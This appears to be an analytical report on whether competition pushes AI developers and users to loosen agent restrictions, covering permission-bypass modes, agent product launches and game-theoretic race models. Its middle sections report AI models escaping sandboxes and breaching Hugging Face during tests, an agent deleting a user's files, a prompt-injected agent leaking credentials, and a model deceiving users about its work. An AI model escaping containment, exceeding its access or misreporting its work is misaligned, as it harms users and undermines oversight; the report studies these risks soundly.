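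Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data on Claude Code from outside Anthropic, also links less supervision to more output. The longest 0.1% of the agent's turns produced about 11 times as many merged pull requests per turn as the shortest 90%, and people were little involved in 83% of those long turns. But the study defines a turn as the work between human inputs, so a turn can only be long if people leave the agent alone. The longest turns also last over an hour, while half of all sessions last a minute or less, so higher output per turn need not mean faster work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests.

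### Codex and other agents

OpenAI has described the same behaviour among Codex users. Before it added an automated reviewer in April 2026, users had to choose between the default, which has a sandbox and prompts, and Full Access, which has neither. In an OpenAI post, Trębacz and colleagues write that the default frustrates users, so some switch to Full Access and others write rules that are far too broad. Inside OpenAI, "a sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One user had a standing rule that let Codex start a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no prompts. The post doesn't give the share of Codex users in Full Access, so it can't be compared with the 25% for Claude Code.

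Their data do show that a sandbox can prevent most interruptions by itself. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 (93%) stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but the automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which agents overstepped their instructions. This is close to auto mode's result, though the two companies used different tests.

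Some agents start with fewer restrictions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes OpenCode as permissive by default. It has no sandbox enforced by the operating system and allows almost everything inside the project folder. It asks for permission mainly before going outside that folder or reading files that usually hold passwords, or when it keeps repeating itself. An engineer who chooses OpenCode therefore gets loose limits without turning anything off.

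*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them (28%), users had let the agent act without permission prompts, which the study attributes to the hundreds of prompts they would otherwise have faced per session. In another 31, the prompts didn't tell the user enough, for example by showing a script's name but not what it would do. Nobody knows what share of all agent work was done without prompts, so these figures can't show how much more dangerous that work was.

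### Who chooses to remove the check

In all these products, as with Codex's "yolo" command, users turn off the permission prompts through a setting that the developer built. Calling bypass mode dangerous puts the responsibility on the user but doesn't make the mode harder to reach. If developers removed it, they would risk losing impatient customers to a product like OpenCode, and some who stayed would write an "allow all Python" rule instead. Employers have more power to prevent bypassing because they can lock the settings for all their employees. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own configuration, which permits only the sandboxed modes, so its engineers cannot simply pick Full Access.

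Developers can also compete by making permission checks less burdensome. Anthropic built auto mode to replace bypass mode, and OpenAI released its automated reviewer about a month later for much the same reason. Some evidence suggests that this draws people back to using checks. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Trębacz and colleagues report that most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured in tokens, now goes through the automated reviewer. Neither company says how many of these people would otherwise have had no check. Anthropic's figure of 25% of sessions starting in bypass mode may date from June, like its figures on rules. If so, bypass mode was still that common about three months after auto mode launched, although some users may not have had access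 to auto mode yet.

Auto mode has also spread well beyond the people it was built for. In March, Anthropic recommended it to users who were already skipping permissions, and to others for tasks where approval wasn't worth the effort. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. A quarter of sessions had been starting in bypass mode, and switching them to auto mode would make them safer, but Anthropic keeps existing preferences unless the user agrees to the change. New users who don't change the settings will start in auto mode instead of approving each action themselves.

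## How far AI companies have let their agents act

The argument's third premise is that some developer will remove the restrictions on its systems. Company decisions are more direct evidence for or against this than the choices of individual programmers, because a programmer who turns off permission prompts decides for one computer, while a company that launches an agent decides what it can reach for everyone who uses it.

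Since 2023, AI companies have given their agents more and more access, usually while keeping a check on the riskiest actions. Their motives are much less clear. A company may widen access because a rival has done so, because customers want it, or because it has come to trust its safeguards. Only the first motive fits the race that Sotala and Yampolskiy described, because even a monopolist would want to please its customers and would widen access once it trusted its safeguards.

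### From plugins to OpenClaw

Between 2023 and early 2026, agents went from looking things up to operating a user's own computer.

| Product | What it could reach | Limits at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI, March 2023) | Outside services such as travel and grocery sites | Few users at first; OpenAI's own browsing plugin could read pages but not submit forms |
| Auto-GPT (open source, March 2023) | The web, and files and programs on the user's computer | The user approved each step unless they turned on "continuous mode" |
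| Computer use (Anthropic, October 2024) | Anything on the computer it controlled | A public test for software developers; Anthropic advised them to use an isolated machine but left them to set it up |
| Operator (OpenAI, January 2025) | Websites, through a browser on OpenAI's servers | Approval before steps such as placing an order |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Websites, connected apps and a computer of its own | Approval before consequential actions |
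| OpenClaw (open source, popular from January 2026) | The user's own computer and any account they connected | An optional sandbox |

The programmer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT a week after OpenAI announced plugins. It called OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly so that the model could plan a task and carry it out. OpenAI had been careful with its own plugins, but it also sold access to GPT-4, and anyone with that access could build a less careful product with it. So the "some developer" in the third premise could be someone who has never trained a model.

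The large companies released their agents within months of one another. OpenAI launched Operator three months after Anthropic launched computer use. A product like that probably takes more than three months to build, so OpenAI had probably started before it saw Anthropic's. Anthropic's launch may have affected when OpenAI released Operator, or it may have had no effect.

OpenAI does not seem to have released ChatGPT agent because it was confident the agent was safe. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. According to an OpenAI help page, once a user signs the agent in to websites or connects apps, it can see emails and files, share those files and change account settings. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it experimental and unsuitable for high-risk uses, The Decoder reported. He advised users to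 give it only the access a task required and wrote, "We don't know exactly what the impacts are going to be". OpenAI planned to refine its safety measures using feedback from real use. A company that expects to learn this way has a reason to launch before it is confident its product is safe, whether or not it has rivals.

OpenClaw went further than any of the companies' own products. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it for free, and people ran it on their own machines and sent it instructions through messaging apps. Unless they set up the sandbox, the agent could do roughly whatever they could. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta employee Summer Yue posted about an OpenClaw agent that deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

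Steinberger had no paying customers to lose, so commercial competition doesn't explain why he released OpenClaw with so few limits. Its popularity showed companies that many people wanted an agent with this much access and would tolerate the risk. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026 to work on personal agents, which suggests the company noticed the demand, though it might have built such agents anyway.

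### Muse and Dots

By the summer of 2026, the large companies were building agents for people who would never install something like OpenClaw. On 9 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which gathers information from a user's apps and files to produce documents. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026), the new models released with it followed a short preview period that gave the Trump administration time to review security concerns.

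Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, for adults in the United States on 8 September (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and pay, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that Meta isolates from everyone else's, and a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet. Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them, and a user can let it read mail without letting it send any. Permissions can also expire (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026).

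Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something, but it carries out lower-risk tasks without a prompt if the user has already authorized them. Meta executives told Axios that they had approval fatigue in mind, which is a real safety reason for fewer prompts. A company that cared only about convenience would also want fewer prompts, so it's unclear from the design which reason mattered more.

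OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Muse. A Dot uses the apps its owner has connected and contacts the owner only when something needs review. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reports that a Dot asks before sensitive actions such as changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software, and that users can write their own rules about what needs permission. When the technology journalist Casey Newton tested a Dot, it declined a radio show's invitation that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

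These products make a weak version of the third premise true, because at least two of the largest AI companies now offer agents with direct access. They don't show a leading developer dropping its limits altogether, as a stronger version would require. Muse launched with more containment than OpenClaw, and both Muse and Dots stop for approval before some of the actions that could hurt their users most.

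### Why the two launches came so close together

OpenAI launched Dots at DevDay, its annual event, alongside more than 20 other products. A source at the company told Forlini that it had held back most major launches for two weeks so that they could all appear there, and that teams had worked long hours to be ready. Forlini presents Dots as a competitor to Muse, which launched three weeks earlier, but DevDay explains the timing at least as well as competition with Muse does. Both companies were also responding to Instinct, a startup whose messaging-based agent had already attracted attention in Silicon Valley, or to the same demand that Instinct had found.

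Pressure from rivals is easier to see at Meta. Six days before it launched Muse, Meta released an improved model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) described the company as trying to keep pace with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had all made major model announcements that week. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the update would help with personal agents. Meta also has a financial reason to let Muse act. Most people can use it free, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. An agent that completes purchases would probably earn Meta more than one that only recommends them.

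Competition may also have pushed Meta to add restrictions. Meta came late to personal agents and advertised Muse's protections as ones "no other agent provides". Customers may value containment in a product that reads their mail and spends their money. When Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown, he argued more broadly that companies already have strong commercial and legal incentives to make AI safe and aligned with its users, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026).

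Muse's record gives this argument mixed support. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta hurried to repair an isolation flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases. Meta had an obvious incentive to fix it, since its own data was at risk. In November, BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described posts in which Meta employees worried that Muse was mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the posts included cases of Muse reading Signal messages and posting bank balances. Meta's incentives did not prevent these incidents, which the company called isolated. Outsiders can't judge how isolated they were without a count of incidents and tasks.

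On 2 December, OpenAI widened access to Dots again, from subscribers paying at least $100 a month to those on the $20 plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, again emphasizes the rivalry, but OpenAI attributes the change to cost. Dots use a lot of computing power, and the new GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about one seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Altman had also cited cost for the limited launch in September, along with a wish to learn how people would use the product. Most users had therefore lacked access to Dots more because of cost than because of any safety rule.

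OpenAI also expanded what a Dot can access. It can now sign in to websites with a password manager, and it will soon have its own email address. Users in the US can let it make purchases, which they still have to approve, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Users can still follow Altman's 2025 advice to give agents as little access as possible, but each new connection makes it less likely that they will.

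### Access inside Anthropic

AI companies also decide how much access agents get to the companies' internal systems. In its May 2026 post on containment, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access had since become routine. The company said this made its developers more productive, but didn't say by how much.

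Anthropic explains the change by weighing the risk of deploying agents against the growing benefits lost by not deploying them. The risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage, or "blast radius", only grows as agents become more capable and gain access.

A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $1 million failure, an expected loss of $10,000. If its work is worth $5,000, the company should refuse. A year later, the chance has fallen to 1 in 1,000, but broader access means a failure would cost $10 million. The expected loss is still $10,000, so if the work is now worth $50,000, the company should accept, even though the worst outcome is ten times as bad.

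The calculation depends on failures becoming rarer, and Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. On one test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. Anthropic also writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's files and network could have stopped this, and it presents such limits as the way to make wide access acceptable.

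This reasoning doesn't involve rivals, and a company without competitors would also lose productivity by leaving its agents idle. Competition could make the loss larger, because a company whose engineers work more slowly may fall behind. Anthropic also sells the same kind of agent that it uses. But whether competition influenced Anthropic's decision isn't public.

The post also describes Anthropic loosening containment for reasons that have little to do with speed. Users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, often can't tell whether a technical command is dangerous, so Anthropic ran the first version entirely inside a virtual machine. Whenever the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the part of the agent that plans and talks to the user outside the machine but kept code execution inside. It says this had minimal impact on security.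 It also moved out some connectors to other software, because they were hard to audit inside the machine, broke when it was updated, and sometimes had to reach programs on the user's real computer.

Some corporate customers' security teams complained that the virtual machine containing Claude also kept out the software they use to watch for attacks. Anthropic now lets these customers retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Customers can therefore press for weaker isolation because they are worried about security, as well as because they are impatient.

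Few companies explain such decisions this fully. Willison, who praised the post, has often complained that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, so it is hard to know how much to trust them. Anthropic's motives are easier to examine than most companies', but the evidence for them comes mainly from Anthropic itself.

### The test incidents of July and August 2026

While companies were expanding what their products could do, several found that agents had reached computers outside the tests they were undergoing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. In July, models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't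 know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also reached outside systems during tests run by the security company Irregular, and so did one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*, Morris attributes these cases to isolation that was set up incorrectly or leaked. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and later found that they had taken unauthorized actions.

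Nobody at these companies chose to release an agent in these incidents, so they matter to the third premise only if the companies had knowingly accepted weaker isolation to save money or time. OpenAI did choose to run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It says it did this to measure what the models could do and work out which safeguards they would need. A developer with no rivals would have the same reason to test this way, because a tightly restricted model may not reveal a dangerous ability.

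OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The tests were meant to show what the models could do, but that is a poor reason for leaving the monitor off, since monitoring wouldn't have stopped them from showing it. The post doesn't explain the decision. Cost is a plausible explanation, because monitoring uses computing power and OpenAI says it is now spending significantly more on monitoring. It is also plausible that the company simply overlooked it.

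Researchers cited by Morris argue that developers largely know how to secure such tests, but that cost and competitive pressure can discourage them from doing so. They may be right in general, but the article offers no evidence that this happened in any of the 2026 cases. Similar failures have also occurred outside the race between the leading labs. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, says his team saw comparable breakouts in 2019. One was partly due to a misconfigured firewall on a founder's home network, a kind of mistake that can happen without competitive pressure.

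In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it intended to deploy. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It also built more isolated sandboxes and required monitoring whenever models at or above a certain capability level use tools in training or tests. If a severe alert goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI says the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". This supports the first premise, that restrictions slow development, and shows that a leading developer accepted delays while its rivals kept releasing models. At the time, Anthropic and Meta were still investigating their own incidents.

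OpenAI released its next model soon after the pause in training. In August the company said it was slowing the release of Astra because tests had found "critical" cybersecurity abilities. It introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its release notes, in the same week as its rivals' announcements. OpenAI may have finished its safeguards by then, or it may have been unwilling to wait longer. Its agents also continued to hack websites during training, as Forlini noted when Dots launched later that month.

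### Models that companies held back

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a developer withholding a capable system. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public because it was too good at finding security flaws in software. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing such flaws. Anthropic explained that the software industry needed time to prepare, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

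Anthropic gave up sales, at least for a while, by restricting who could use Mythos Preview. This is evidence against the idea that competition forces every developer to release whatever it can. But restricting who can use a model is different from restricting what the model can reach. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a digest of Anthropic's technical report on the model. Glasswing's partners, which included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, also had access. A containment regime that covered only public releases would have missed both groups.

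Anthropic also never meant to hold back such models permanently. WaveSpeed, a software vendor, quotes Anthropic's "eventual goal" of enabling users to deploy them safely at scale. In May, Anthropic said it expected wider release to become appropriate as safeguards matured and defenders secured critical systems. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It kept another new model, Mythos 5, for vetted partners.

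Defenders could not have repaired every important system in nine weeks, so the release must have depended heavily on safeguards in the model or on a judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable. It came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public (Fortune, 2026). A company about to seek investors has strong reasons both to show that it can sell its best work and to avoid a disaster, and the timing alone doesn't show which mattered more to Anthropic.

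In September, the day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. That would be a serious fault in an agent with access to someone's email and bank details. OpenAI launched Dots with the older GPT-6 Astra instead, which it said was much better aligned. Because it had another model ready, OpenAI could reject an unsafe one without delaying its answer to Muse.

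## When a developer gains by dropping restrictions

The conduct of AI companies can't show whether competition drives them, because most of their decisions would also make sense for a company without rivals. Economists and game theorists instead make assumptions about what each developer could win or lose, then work out when it would gain by dropping restrictions.

### Two developers, two tables

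Suppose developers A and B both sell billing agents, and each has to decide whether to keep its restrictions. If both keep them, each earns $3 million. If only A drops them, its faster agent takes customers from B, so A earns $4 million and B earns $1 million. If both drop them, neither gains customers, and accidents reduce each one's profit to $2 million.

| Profit of A, then B ($ millions) | B keeps restrictions | B drops restrictions |
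|---|---|---|
| **A keeps restrictions** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops restrictions** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $1 million more by dropping its restrictions, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop them and earn $2 million each, although they would have earned $3 million each if both had kept them.

Now suppose customers care about accidents. If A alone drops its restrictions, it has to offer discounts worth $1.5 million to stop customers from switching to B, which is more careful. If both drop them, customers have no careful developer to switch to, so neither has to offer a discount.

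| Profit of A, then B ($ millions) | B keeps restrictions | B drops restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps restrictions** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A drops restrictions** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. A now does best by copying B. If both keep their restrictions, neither has a reason to change, but the same is true if both drop them.

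In the stag hunt, A will keep its restrictions if it is confident enough that B will too. If p is the probability that B keeps its restrictions, A earns 3p + (1 − p) on average by keeping its own and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) by dropping them. Keeping them is better when p is above two thirds, so an inspection that raised A's confidence from 50% to 90% would change its decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would drop its restrictions even if it were certain that B would keep them, because it would earn $4 million instead of $3 million. Changing A's decision there requires changing the payoffs, for example with a fine of more than $1 million for dropping restrictions.

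Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but a change that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma. It therefore matters a great deal which of the two situations developers are in.

### Which game developers are in

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, argues that whether a developer gains by building superintelligence depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be. If nobody builds it, everyone's payoff is zero. A developer that builds it alone gets a payoff of W, or −D if the system causes a disaster, which has probability q. If its rival is holding back, the developer gains by building only when q is less than W / (W + D). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each developer does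 best to hold back if the other does.

The threshold is 50% if a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, and 10% if it would be nine times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so they could rationally hold back if they were sure that everyone else would. But W and D depend on what the decision-maker cares about. One commenter pointed out that W might be enormous for a leader who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age.

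The calculation changes if the rival is already building. In the post's model, whoever wins has the same chance of causing a disaster, so joining the race changes who gets the prize but not the chance of disaster. The expected harm from a disaster is the same whether or not the developer joins, so it cancels out of the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds its theory on this cancellation. In Tan's model, making the catastrophe worse deters no one and only widens the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which developers deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it.

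This appears to contradict *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which found that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of racing exceed the advantage of being first. Tan's explanation is that the paper models a choice made before the race starts, whereas Tan models a race already under way. In the stag-hunt table, the first case is the column where B keeps its restrictions, and the second is the column where B has dropped them.

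The cancellation also requires that a second reckless developer adds no danger. That may be roughly true of a single catastrophe that ends the race, but it is false for ordinary agents, since two companies with unrestricted billing agents will delete about twice as many invoices as one. A developer that drops its restrictions because its rival has done so still causes more accidents, and has to consider the damage they will do.

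### Racing to the precipice

In the best-known model of this kind, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

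A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the reduction only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

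The table applies their formulas with μ = 2. At that value, a team that drops every precaution can make up half of the largest possible gap in capability.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

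Less enmity makes the race safer, and here more teams make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, information also makes it more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team needs only enough of a lead to discourage the runner-up, so it sets its safety at its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

More teams can also make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

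The most useful quantity in the model for containment is μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determined μ, and that people could do little except favour lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Sandboxing software that lets an agent work without constant prompts similarly reduces the advantage of removing restrictions. A less capable team can't overtake a better one by removing a restriction if doing so gains it only a little speed.

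### What later models changed

The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that the race has one finish and one winner, that the best score always wins, and that any team can achieve perfect safety by going slowly enough. The paper acknowledges that teams might also differ in their enmity, know their rivals' capabilities only roughly, or adjust their choices over time.

The effect of information changes when luck helps decide the winner. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the weaker one sometimes wins. In this model, publishing capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private, unless small leads almost guarantee victory. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and this usually outweighs the extra danger when they learn they are close.

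The value of being first is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that AI development may be a race to stay ahead with no finish line. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries gain little by giving up safety rules for speed because leads disappear quickly, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri is writing about regulation, but the argument also applies to a company considering dropping a sandbox. It is weaker when customers are slow to switch. Someone who has connected their email, calendar and passwords to one company's agent may stay with it long after a rival's has caught up.

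In other models, firms have a reason to race even when they expect to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share to speed, and above a critical number they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the same model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution has some power to slow the race, because its rivals should then slow down too.

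In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also finds that rivals only partly match one lab's slowdown, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's example, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

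Gan separates two reasons that labs race. They are competing for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan removes the two reasons from the model in both possible orders and averages the results. On average, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. That figure assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25%, competition's share falls to 44%. So a good deal of the problem could remain even if no lab cared about being first. Labs in the model choose how fast to do research, but their safety effort is fixed, so the results apply to containment only to the extent that dropping restrictions speeds up research.

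Firms can also respond to each other over time. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A gains $1 million in the first year by dropping its restrictions. If B then drops its own for good, A makes $1 million less in every later year than if both had kept their restrictions. A developer that expects to stay in business may decide that the first year's gain isn't worth the later losses.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. When the risk is high, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because the leader does better by slowing down briefly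 even if its rival never does.

At intermediate risk, a firm can't get the better outcome if it slows down and its rival doesn't. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that difference is enough to make it race.

Restraint also becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a serious problem for containment because outsiders usually can't see what access a company gives the agents that do its own research, even though they can see that a product stops for approval before it sends an email.

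### What an accident costs the developer

The most obvious objection to the second premise is that accidents are expensive for whoever causes them. A company whose agent deletes customers' records will lose business and may have to pay damages. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't all race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If the same were true of AI companies, a reckless developer would usually lose money.

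However, a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose that dropping restrictions earns a developer $5 million but carries a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and that a court would make the developer pay for all of it.

| What the firm is worth | Expected loss to the firm | Net result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2% of $10 million = $0.2 million | Gains $4.8 million |
| $250 million | 2% of $250 million = $5 million | Breaks even |
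| $1 billion or more | 2% of $1 billion = $20 million | Loses $15 million |

The expected harm is $20 million in every row. The smallest firm goes bankrupt if the accident happens, and its victims bear the remaining $990 million of harm. Limited liability normally protects the owners' personal wealth, so they gain from a gamble that a firm able to pay in full would refuse.

The table strengthens Sotala's remark that start-ups have more reason to gamble than established companies, because it shows that they also have less to lose. A start-up's small size doesn't necessarily limit the harm it can do, since it can build its agent on a large company's model, as Auto-GPT did.

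The history of personal agents fits this pattern only loosely. OpenClaw had fewer limits than the large companies' agents, but Steinberger gave it away, so he wasn't taking a commercial gamble. Being behind also doesn't always make a gamble worthwhile. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, a laggard that isn't very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

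A large company is in the same position as the start-up if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a shortcut with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. It would gain from the shortcut if the benefit to it were more than $0.5 billion. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that companies may give too little weight to catastrophic failures if their losses are limited to what they can pay. Greater wealth therefore makes a company more careful about harms like deleted invoices, but does much less to make it careful about the kind of disaster that Sotala and Yampolskiy feared.

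People may also take risks when the harm would fall entirely on themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

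Players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum was 90%, and the 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly. They were more likely to choose it after their rival had done so, and falling behind also seems to have made them less careful. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need testing in a new experiment. A company with lawyers and a board may also respond to risk differently from a volunteer playing a short game. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a developer will stay careful just because an accident would hurt it.

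### Reputation, insurance and customers

An accident can cost a company future sales as well as compensation, because it damages the company's reputation. But this loss is also limited by bankruptcy, and a little-known start-up has little reputation to lose. Reputation also suffers only if customers learn about the accident and know whom to blame. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and cite evidence that safety failures affect reputation in more complicated ways than simple theory suggests.

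OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in is the best example for the objection. OpenAI may have paused partly to protect its reputation, but it may also have feared regulation or a worse accident. Tan predicts that disasters short of a global catastrophe won't deter developers, because the winner still takes everything. But the pause shows that an accident can slow a leading developer for at least some weeks, and Tan's prediction may be too strong for a market where several companies can profit at once.

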